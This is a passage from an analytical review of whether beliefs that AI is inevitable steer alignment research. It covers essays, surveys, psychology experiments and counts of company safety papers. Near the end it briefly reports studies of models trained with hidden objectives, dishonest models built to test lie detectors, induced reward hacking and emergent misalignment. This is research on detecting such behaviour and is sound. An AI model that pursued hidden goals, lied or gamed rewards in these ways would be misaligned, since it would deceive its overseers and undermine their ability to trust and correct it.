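The clearest example of a stronger belief in inevitability shaping priorities is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that Anthropic had talked mostly about risks because the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seemed inevitable to him, driven by powerful market forces, while the risks were not predetermined and people's actions could change them a great deal. He therefore saw more leverage in working on risks. As critics suspect, a belief in inevitability is a stated reason for directing effort here, but it is a reason to do more safety work. It discourages effort on whether, and in what form, anyone builds the technology.

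### The strongest case for inevitability

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, go further than any of these authors. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the course of civilization is "predetermined by hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argue that people can only delay its arrival by putting barriers in its way.

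Barnett and colleagues argue that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which people find soon after it comes within reach. They note that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886, on different continents. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracies that collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 soon after, in 2022. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) drew much the same lesson from simultaneous invention, suggesting that if we could replay history, the same inventions should arrive in a very similar order.

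They then argue that people restrained some technologies because giving them up was easy. Countries could limit nuclear power because coal and gas are substitutes, and human cloning would take decades to give anybody an advantage. Restraint fails, in their view, when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match, as nuclear weapons did. They think AI is such a technology, and that AI which replaces workers will beat AI which assists them. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without a cleaner. The essay thus claims both that nobody can stop AI and that no other design can compete with AI that replaces workers.

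A critic on the forum LessWrong accepted that inventions depend on earlier ones but denied that history therefore converges. *human agency at stake*, a follow-up post by a colleague, summarizes the objection: a few events and people have outsized effects, so the outcomes of technology diverge. Movable type is a good example. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but Chinese needs thousands of characters, and the invention changed much less in China than in Europe. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, is a weaker example. His decision shows that one person can matter, but not that a technology can take another course, since both sides had already built the missiles.

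Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, disputes the historical evidence for inevitability. Mesoamericans built long paved roads and put wheels on toys, but never on carts. Renewable energy was uncompetitive until governments and investors paid for years of development. The AI industry itself came out of choices that did not maximize anyone's profit. Google published the design behind today's language models, and donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, without expecting a return. Drago also thinks the theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say afterwards that a technology people held back had no decisive advantage.

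That complaint is fair to the essay as written. Barnett and colleagues could repair the theory by naming in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage, and AI would belong on that list far more plausibly than human cloning, so the argument has some force. The stories about Google and OpenAI are a weaker objection. They are evidence that people hastened AI, but Barnett and colleagues already accept that people can hasten or delay a technology, and deny only that humanity can forgo it altogether.

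This concession covers most of what matters for alignment research, because a ten-year delay could decide whether a safety method is ready in time, even if the same technology eventually gets built. A reader could accept the entire essay and still favor pacing.

The essay also uses inevitability to justify a decision. It opens with the founders' choice between building agents that replace workers and tools that help them, which they call a false choice because somebody will build the agents anyway. But they also argue that full automation is desirable and that people should speed it up, and they end by advertising jobs for software engineers. Wanting full automation gives them a reason to build the agents whether or not it is inevitable, so nothing in the essay suggests that they would have chosen differently without the belief. Drago suspects that the talk of inevitability is meant to attract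 scarce engineers. That seems plausible, although Drago also co-founded an AI startup and wants the same engineers to build tools that keep people employed.

### Two arguments against it that lead to different research

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) for people who feared that AI might kill everyone. She believed they had dismissed the idea of slowing it down with very little thought. She argued against picturing AI as an arms race, in which each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other side does. If the AI would probably kill its builder as well, winning is worth very little, and a competitor who understands this has a reason to stop even if a rival continues. The race may then look unavoidable partly because people misjudge the stakes, a mistake they can correct by talking to each other.

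Grace also considered races in which safety work might save the winner, which is close to Anthropic's situation. Anthropic's strategy works if a careful developer is much safer than its rivals and its entry doesn't speed everyone up. Her essay analyzes incentives but offers no evidence on whether companies or governments would see them as she does. It does undermine the inference that nobody can stop because there is competition. MIRI has since moved in the same direction and now campaigns for a halt.

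Narayanan and Kapoor also reject inevitability, but they would agree with Grace about little else. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer policies that make society more resilient. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a later talk in the newsletter that continues the essay, says that organizations have not really begun to rebuild themselves around AI, even in software engineering.

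Todd's scorecard supports this view's claims about adoption, because capabilities beat almost every forecast while the effect on GDP and employment stayed small. The claim that matters most for alignment research, that control needs no technical breakthroughs, is harder to check.

These two essays suggest that what researchers would do if they stopped believing in inevitability depends on what else they believe, though critics sometimes write as though such researchers would move to safer designs. A reader persuaded by Grace might try to slow AI down, and might then find slow, ambitious research more worthwhile because there would be time to finish it. A reader who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might spend the money on defending hospitals and power grids, and do less alignment research of any kind.

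### The charge against alignment research

The critique most directly relevant to alignment research comes from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that people first assume, with some probability, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist, then treat this as given and let it constrain every other choice. They argue that AGI should be treated as one possible outcome, which policy can promote or avoid. In their account, the public stops asking what kinds of AI it wants and who should develop them, and the debate turns to how to align superintelligence with human values, "given that it is coming".

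In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan describes what he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be happening there, and governments put off regulation. This leaves alternative approaches short of resources. People who might have worked on explainable AI help to scale language models instead, and young academics choose topics where they see money and prestige. He argues that treating alignment as the central problem presupposes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical, when it may be political.

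Researchers could test these claims about self-fulfilling expectations with data on careers and funding. O'Sullivan cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but gives no figures on researchers' careers or funding for alternative approaches. Müller and Spielkamp point to money for alignment research itself: OpenAI's grants for research on superhuman systems, $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety, and the UK's Alignment Project. Yet a funder would make the same grants if they thought governments could stop AI but probably wouldn't.

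Both critiques also tend to treat forecasts as determinism. Müller and Spielkamp quote two philosophers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that business could go on as usual only if current trends in AI ground to a halt. They may be right or wrong about the trends, but their claim doesn't rule out someone halting them on purpose. O'Sullivan notes that people have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That objection was persuasive for a long time, but it is weaker now that AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected.

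Still, there is a danger that researchers will start to treat a guess as a premise, and this could happen most easily in nearcasting. Karnofsky labels his assumption clearly, but a team that spends three years on Magma's problems may come to treat Magma's situation as its own, without anyone having argued for that.

### Four scholarly analyses

Four academic studies have tried to analyze this kind of writing. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the history of the idea of inevitability. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) codes what executives and investors have published, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two chief executives' essays.

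| Study | Texts | Method | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | One each from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Close reading under four headings, including determinism versus agency | All three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy |
| Fisher and Severini | No fixed sample; writers from Henry Adams in 1904 to the present | Interpretive history | Belief in transformative AI depends on assumptions about history, and competition reinforces it |
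| Pérez-Urbina | 14 texts by seven executives and investors, 2017 to 2025 | Coding of individual sentences, with two scores per text | 10 of the 14 combine a utopian future with technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress |
| Barkett | Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, both 2024 | Close comparative reading | Both make AI's arrival look like the natural next stage of history |

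Oldenburg and Papyshev's finding that risk advocates, accelerationists and critics are all determinists depends on counting conditional warnings, like MIRI's, as determinism. They count Andreessen because he treats free markets and technology as the only route to prosperity, but that is a view about what works best. He also calls the precautionary principle an enemy that would have prevented nearly all past progress, so he evidently thinks people can stop technology and fears they will. All three texts are urgent in tone and offer readers only one way out. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a more relevant earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable.

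Fisher and Severini draw a more useful distinction between people who think a transformation by AI is certain and people who think it is likely. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge was in the first group. In 1983 he was more certain that machines would transcend humanity than of how it would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was in the second, since he said the outcome depended on whether current trends continued and whether superintelligence was technically possible. Christiano and the Google DeepMind team also belong in the second group.

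Fisher and Severini suspect that the cautious view relies on the confident view's numbers. Bostrom used surveys of experts, and in one of them only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. That was a fair criticism of a 2014 book, but it matters less now that forecasters can use years of measured progress. Some of the paper's skeptical evidence has held up less well. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI learning from people won't outperform them, but AI has since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve.

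Fisher and Severini end the paper by claiming that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Vinge described the same mechanism in 1993, arguing that everyone who expects the technology wants to reach it first. The argument is reasonable for companies and states, whose money affects what gets built, but Fisher and Severini don't test it, and it would apply only weakly to alignment researchers.

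Pérez-Urbina has the most systematic method. The study starts from 19 people with power over AI, including company heads and the managing partners of venture capital firms, and finds 32 eligible texts. It keeps two from each of the seven who had published the most on the subject. Each sentence can receive codes for faith in technology or for doubts about it. The codes carry weights of 1 or 2, and the study counts them per thousand words to give a total P for technology and a total A against it. Two scores follow:

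- adherence = P − A
- balance = min(P, A) / (P + A)

Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. In the paper's example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences with a weight of 2 and four with a weight of 1. Per thousand words, that gives (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8. Dismissive replies to concerns add 2, so P is 10. If A is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is one third.

The executives varied widely. Andreessen's two texts were among the most one-sided in favor of technology, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged risk and then justified or resolved it in technology's favor. In the remaining text, the author acknowledged no risk. Pérez-Urbina warns that two texts by one person may differ because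 of the audience, not because the person has changed their mind.

The coding is limited evidence about inevitability and alignment for two reasons. First, a single code covers technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so an author who calls AI the main source of future prosperity gets the same mark as one who thinks nobody can stop it. Ten is therefore the maximum number of texts that pair utopia with inevitability. Second, the scheme counts a technical solution to a concern about AI as support for the doctrine and gives it the higher weight. Alignment research consists largely of such solutions, so a research agenda could score as techno-supremacist even if it contains nothing about the future.

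Barkett explains well how an essay can make a decision look like an event. Altman sums up decades of competing approaches and enormous investment in three words, "deep learning worked", and writes of a path to the Intelligence Age as if it had existed before anyone chose to take it. Barkett's reading of Amodei is less convincing. It relies mainly on a passage about liberal democracy, which Amodei hedges by saying humanity was heading there "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei's passage on leverage would support the reading much better because it calls the development of AI itself seemingly inevitable, but Barkett mentions it only for its other rhetorical uses.

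Barkett infers from the similarity between the two essays that a leading AI company's position pushes its head toward this kind of writing. Two essays are little evidence for that conclusion, and Barkett concedes that there is no comparable company that writes differently to compare them with. A simpler explanation could be that Amodei worked with Altman at OpenAI before he left to found Anthropic. Barkett does not claim that either essay persuaded its readers.

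### Which texts count as evidence

A research agenda is better evidence than an executive's essay of why a team chose its research, because the people who wrote the agenda made the decision they explain. The Google DeepMind agenda, Christiano's essay and Anthropic's case for studying large models are all evidence of this kind. An executive who writes for the public about the future of civilization may have approved the safety team's budget, but the essay rarely explains why the team studies one thing and not another. Amodei's paragraph on leverage is unusual in explaining a decision, but that decision is how much Anthropic talks about risk, not which experiments it runs.

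The reasons researchers give in writing are also incomplete. A researcher can put "powerful AI may come soon" in the introduction to a paper, but is unlikely to write "my employer sells this model" or "I didn't want to learn a new field." So even honest researchers probably overstate the influence of their beliefs about the future, compared with access, money and habit.

The three analyses with a fixed sample cover 16 different texts in total. Only one of those texts, DAIR's research philosophy, sets out how a group chooses what to study, and DAIR does not work on alignment. A more informative study could collect research agendas and calls for proposals, both for frontier systems and for alternative development paths, and have readers who don't know the hypothesis mark which claims each argument needs. If frontier-focused agendas often depend on the claim that nobody can stop AI, that would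 support the critics. If they depend mainly on a forecast and on what researchers can do this year, as the agendas discussed above do, the narrative is probably less important than critics believe.

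## What researchers say when asked, and experiments on people told an outcome is certain

Researchers might give some of the reasons their papers leave out in interviews or anonymous surveys. In experiments, researchers choose at random who is told that an outcome is certain, so a difference between the groups can't come from who was already inclined to believe it.

### How newcomers learn which problems matter

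*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examines how people in AI safety build and maintain a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Many members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The study covers four places where the community forms: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

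It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums that debate how AI will shape humanity's future. The student decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job building large language models, and spends evenings reading forum papers about making them safer. By the end, the student's colleagues build language models and the student's friends write about them, so nobody has to tell the student that AI is unstoppable.

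Most of the AI safety recruits Ahmed described in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and many had read the same few books. She said they posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because everyone thought the problem was urgent.

Funding brought people into the field from outside. Ahmed's team began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was financing the field through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used the fund's grants to buy a semester free of teaching and never looked into the ideas behind the money. Ahmed also kept meeting people who liked the effective altruism community but disagreed with some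 of its ideas. Both groups could end up doing the field's research without sharing its beliefs about the future.

Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that contains the study, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. He argued that such recruitment pulls scientists and policy staff into one ideology and hides other paths. Congressional fellows don't choose alignment projects, though, so this is better evidence of influence on policy than on alignment research.

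The study usefully describes how priorities spread, but it can't establish that the community changed anyone's research. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join a forum about it. To separate this selection from the forum's influence, Ahmed's team would have needed to compare members with similar researchers who never joined, or to know what members planned to study before joining. Members may also agree because they found the same arguments convincing, and they could share these priorities without believing that nobody can stop AI.

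The researchers are also critics of the community they describe. Ahmed told Overthink that institutions had fallen for "hype" and that the public release of ChatGPT was a marketing stunt. That explanation of the field's growth was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, after two years in which capabilities exceeded most forecasts.

Other work suggests that the community is less uniform. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruist work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found that its ambitions to direct the production of knowledge were varied and contested. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 conference paper, maps who publishes with whom in AI safety and finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. Émile Torres, a former member of the movement and now a harsh critic, told Hendrix about contacts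 at Google DeepMind who just work on specific technical problems and reject the worldview that Torres thinks inspired the company, so their jobs explain their research better than that worldview does.

The charge of insularity has some support. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. One such strength is outside checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did not code a matching set of ordinary machine learning papers, so the pilot can't show that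 alignment research is worse in this respect.

Ahmed came to AI safety through a different narrative, the supposed race between the United States and China. When Ahmed asked people in China whether they felt they were in an arms race, they often said no, according to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. Informal conversations can't establish what the Chinese government intends, but they are a first check on the belief that a rival will keep developing AI.

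### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

In early 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported the answers in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The company recruited almost everyone through posts on two forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many researchers saw the posts. People who don't read those forums are presumably missing. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, though 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organization.

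Respondents rated evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) as the most promising kinds of research. They rated methods for today's kind of system, such as finetuning models and removing deception, next highest. They were less keen on having AI solve alignment, and least keen on theoretical work, which included provably safe architectures. Roughly two-thirds of respondents seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development.

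That combination is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the critics' argument. Most of these researchers did not treat the speed of AI as something to accept, yet as a group they still preferred research on current models. But a researcher could support a pause, think it has no chance of happening, and study frontier systems for that reason. Testing the inevitability narrative would require asking researchers whether governments could slow AI, as well as whether they should.

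AE Studio released the anonymous responses, so researchers could still compare how supporters and opponents of slowing AI development rate provably safe architectures. The two groups should give about equal ratings if tractability or access to models explains the preference for frontier-focused work. With about 83 people in one group and 42 in the other, and answers that typically vary by a point within each group, the comparison would reliably detect only a gap of about half a point or more on the five-point scale, so it could miss a small effect of belief.

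The Google DeepMind team passed over approaches with stronger guarantees because of time pressure, but time pressure doesn't fully explain the low rating of theory here. AE Studio's respondents generally did not expect AGI within five years, or before spring 2029, and they still put theory last. Some of them may have expected it in six or seven years, which is still too soon for a slow programme. Their forecast also looks worse now than it did then, and the five-year timeline they wrongly attributed to their colleagues may turn out to be more accurate than their own.

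AE Studio suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is direct, measurable and prestigious, and that the field is stuck on a local optimum, better than anything nearby but not the best available. The company has a stake in this interpretation because it wants more work on neglected approaches, including its own. But respondents also seemed dissatisfied with the field, since they generally denied that current research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well.

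Those answers fit the trap in the worked example, in which each researcher stays because the others do. Respondents also predicted their colleagues' research preferences accurately, so misreading one another isn't why they stay. To find out whether respondents are in this trap, AE Studio would have had to ask what they would work on if half the field moved to other research.

The effective altruists did misjudge one another's views. They predicted that their community would rate AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 on average, but the actual average was 3.84. AE Studio points out that funding followed the predicted ranking of causes more closely than the real one. It suggests that members had inferred the community's priorities from what large funders such as Open Philanthropy chose to support. If so, a funder can change what people believe their community values without changing what those people value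 themselves, and a young researcher who wants to fit in might act on that belief.

Interviews can link a person's forecast to their priorities more closely than averages can. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field, in interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, what they expected to happen and which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most. They were told to answer from their own picture of the world and not to defer to others, a sensible precaution in a close community. But the questions changed as the interviews went on, so readers can't treat them as a small survey.

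### What AI researchers said about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a broader group about the scaling forecast. Its panel on the future of AI research worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and AAAI (2025) published the report in March. According to The Decoder, 475 people answered the accompanying survey, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. Another 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

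Of these respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a judgment on large language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general.

Whether the answer was right depends on what respondents meant by it. Those who meant that bigger pretraining runs alone would not be enough can still claim to be right, given how much reinforcement learning has contributed, but those who expected large trained networks to stall soon were wrong, as Todd's scorecard shows. The survey did not ask respondents to commit to a date or a test, so none of them has to admit being wrong.

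These answers show that many AI researchers did not believe in scaling while companies were betting on it. Investors put $56 billion of venture capital into generative AI in 2024, according to Live Science. So these doubts were not enough to redirect the money, which weakens the idea that alignment researchers could change AI's path just by changing their minds.

In the same survey, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose AGI. The wording probably inflated the majority, since few people would oppose acceptable risk. We can also learn little about alignment research from this result, because the popular answer covers both making a frontier model's risks acceptable and building a different kind of system.

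### Experiments on likely and certain outcomes

Surveys can't easily show whether researchers' expectations shape their preferences or the reverse. If researchers who like frontier work also think frontier systems are inevitable, either belief or preference may have come first. Psychologists recognize both patterns. In wishful thinking, people judge an event likelier because they want it, and in rationalization, they come to want an event because they think it is likely.

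Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested for rationalization by changing how likely an event seemed. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave a questionnaire to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each questionnaire included one of five forecasts, attributed to experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore, through a tie, to an equally large win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

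Republicans rated Bush higher when he seemed likelier to win, and did the same for Gore. Democrats rated Gore lower when he seemed likely to lose, and rated Bush modestly higher. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern, which Kay and colleagues attributed to their caring less about the result.

The forecast may have influenced people because it showed them what other voters thought, so the second experiment removed that possibility. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or a small increase or decrease in tuition fees. Students rated a large change as more desirable the more likely it was, even if it was an increase. Likelihood made no difference when the change was small.

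The effects were real but modest. A standard measure of size, partial eta squared, gives the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. It equals F × d₁ / (F × d₁ + d₂), where F is the test statistic and d₁ and d₂ are its degrees of freedom. Applied to the F values that Kay and colleagues report, it gives these figures:

| Rating | Share due to stated likelihood | Share due to what people already wanted |
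| --- | --- | --- |
| Bush presidency | 4% | 42% (party) |
| Gore presidency | 6% | 39% (party) |
| Tuition change | 6% (extra effect of likelihood when the change was large) | 60% (increase or decrease) |

Forecasts changed people's ratings a little, but almost nobody switched sides. People also only partly believed the forecasts. In a separate check with 183 students, raising the stated chance from 20% to 80% raised the perceived likelihood from 4.26 to only 6.00 on a nine-point scale. AI researchers are probably at least as skeptical of an essay on the inevitability of AI.

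Telling people that a restriction is certain can have the opposite effect from telling them it is very likely. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tried to reconcile evidence that people make the best of restrictions with evidence that they rebel against them. Participants read that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the lower limits would definitely become law, and others that they probably would but politicians might still vote them down. Compared with participants who read nothing about a law, those who thought it was certain supported the lower limits more, and those who thought it could still fail supported them less.

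This is the best experimental support for separating inevitability narratives from urgent warnings. "This will happen" encouraged acceptance, while "this will happen unless someone stops it" encouraged resistance, even though the two claims may differ by only a few percentage points of probability. If the result carries over to AI, the warnings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which some scholars classify as deterministic, should encourage resistance rather than the acceptance those scholars fear.

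*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, that used real events instead of hypothetical laws. Each compared people's attitudes just before and just after a change they knew was coming. San Franciscans rationalized a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days after it began, as did Ontarians with a smoking ban and Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. So people rationalize a change more once it takes effect than when they only know it is coming.

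Laurin didn't control when the changes happened, and news coverage or the events themselves could have shifted opinions too. Kay and colleagues had made the same criticism of earlier studies that compared voters before and after an election. Comparing opinions from only a few days before and after a change leaves less time for other influences, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Rationalization makes people like what they think is coming, so someone who rationalized advanced AI would worry about it less and might leave alignment research or never join it. Yet AE Studio's respondents cared about AI as much as any partisan cares about an election, and about two-thirds of them still wanted it slowed or paused. If belief in inevitability steers such people toward frontier systems, the calculation in the worked example is a more likely reason than rationalization: a researcher dislikes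 a future but expects it and prepares for it. Rationalization may matter more for company staff, whose work brings that future closer and who have more to gain from thinking well of it.

### An experiment on choosing projects

All these experiments measured attitudes toward an outcome, not choices about what to work on. In a direct test, alignment researchers would choose projects after reading different accounts of what companies and governments can do.

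The experiment should vary belief in the scaling forecast separately from belief that nobody can slow AI. Each researcher would read two briefings. One would present the best evidence either that current methods will keep improving or that they will stall. The other would present the best case either that governments could slow AI or that they could not. Randomly assigning the version of each briefing would create four groups. The briefings should use real evidence and arguments, since researchers would notice an invented panel of experts and might resent it.

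Each researcher would then divide real money between proposals for frontier-focused work and proposals for alternative development paths, and a funder would commit to paying out a randomly chosen set of these allocations. Independent reviewers would match the proposals beforehand for quality, cost and access to equipment. Researchers would also estimate the chance that the world takes the frontier path, because a null result could otherwise mean either that beliefs don't matter or that the briefing was unconvincing. In the worked example, researchers switch at 75%, so a briefing that lowers their estimate from 95% to 90% should change nobody's choice.

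The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 70% of researchers put most of their money into frontier work after reading that nobody can slow AI, and 55% do so after reading that governments can. An experiment would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With AE Studio's 125 respondents, it would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 24 points. Having each person judge several sets of proposals would help detect smaller gaps.

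A single briefing can't reproduce years of forums, friends and job offers, so this experiment would probably understate the influence that Ahmed and colleagues describe. A fellowship for new alignment researchers could run a slower version. It could randomly assign half of its fellows to start with essays that treat frontier systems as given and the other half with essays on whether and how to build something else. A year later, it should record what each fellow is working on and ask why. If the two halves gave different reasons but had chosen the same kinds of projects, the narrative would be affecting how fellows justify their work but not what they work on.

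## Which alignment research gets published

Published papers show what researchers chose to work on, even when the researchers don't explain their reasons. If inevitability narratives have the effect critics describe, most papers should be about making current models safer, and few about building AI in some other way. Counts of papers show this pattern clearly, but they are much weaker evidence of its cause.

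### What three companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper into the one category that fitted it best. The figures below come from their corrected version, because a bug in their code left some relevant papers out of the first.

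| Kind of research | What it involves | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on people's judgments, including judgments of work that people can't easily check | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out from a model's internal numbers how it reasons | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Making models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
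| Safety evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing a model's tendency to acquire power or resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Building AI on a different and safer basis, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
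| Model organisms of misalignment | Building a misbehaving model on purpose in order to study it | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reducing risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The first four categories account for 86% of the papers. Safety by design is the only category about alternative development paths, and it has two papers in 31 months. Model organisms and control are also neglected, with one paper between them, but they aren't alternatives because research in both areas assumes today's kind of model.

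One company can account for most of the papers in a category. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 19 interpretability papers, though they once give the total as 17, apparently a leftover from before the correction. They suggest that this high share may reflect Anthropic's history and values more than anything about AI companies in general.

### What companies gain from each kind of research

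Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company stands to gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives. Safety work can improve a company's reputation with customers and potential employees, help it comply with regulation, and make its models more useful.

Human feedback does well on all three. Researchers developed the main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful and less likely to insult people. The same category includes slower ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the techniques that were ready to use.

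Companies have a less direct incentive to do interpretability research. Customers barely notice it, but it impresses the engineers a company wants to hire, and several governments were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable. Evaluations help a company show regulators that its models are safe. But the company also has a reason to write its own tests, and perhaps to make them easy to pass, so Delaney and colleagues wanted governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations too.

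Model organisms looked unattractive to companies because deliberately building a deceptive model may frighten the public, strengthen the case for regulation, and create evidence that could be used to show negligence if a product later causes harm. Safety by design looked unattractive because it is slow and speculative. Delaney and colleagues thought it unlikely to make near-future systems more useful, at least while scaling and existing techniques keep working well.

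That last condition makes it hard to separate commercial usefulness from the inevitability narrative as explanations for why research concentrates on frontier systems. Here, commercial usefulness depends on a forecast that scaling will keep working, though not on the stronger belief that nobody can slow AI down. If executives came to expect scaling to stall, safety by design would become a better investment for purely commercial reasons.

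The analysis has two other weaknesses. Delaney and colleagues gave no scores, and they already knew which topics were popular when they explained why companies would like them, so the fit between incentives and counts is only a weak test of their explanation. They also left out the values of staff and leaders, because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. But staff may have a lot of influence over that choice. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they want to.

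### How the forecast turned out

Delaney and colleagues made testable predictions. They expected companies to gain little incentive to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and thought these fields might progress slowly without outside money. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. Arb Research's list of papers and blog posts from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 allows a rough check on the first year or so.

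The prediction about model organisms was wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI produced at least four pieces of work on them that year, compared with one paper from all three companies in the previous count. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could find it, assembled a set of dishonest models to test lie detectors, and showed that training on documents about reward hacking can induce reward hacking. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Some of these were blog posts, which Delaney and colleagues would have left out, but the increase is too large for that to explain fully.

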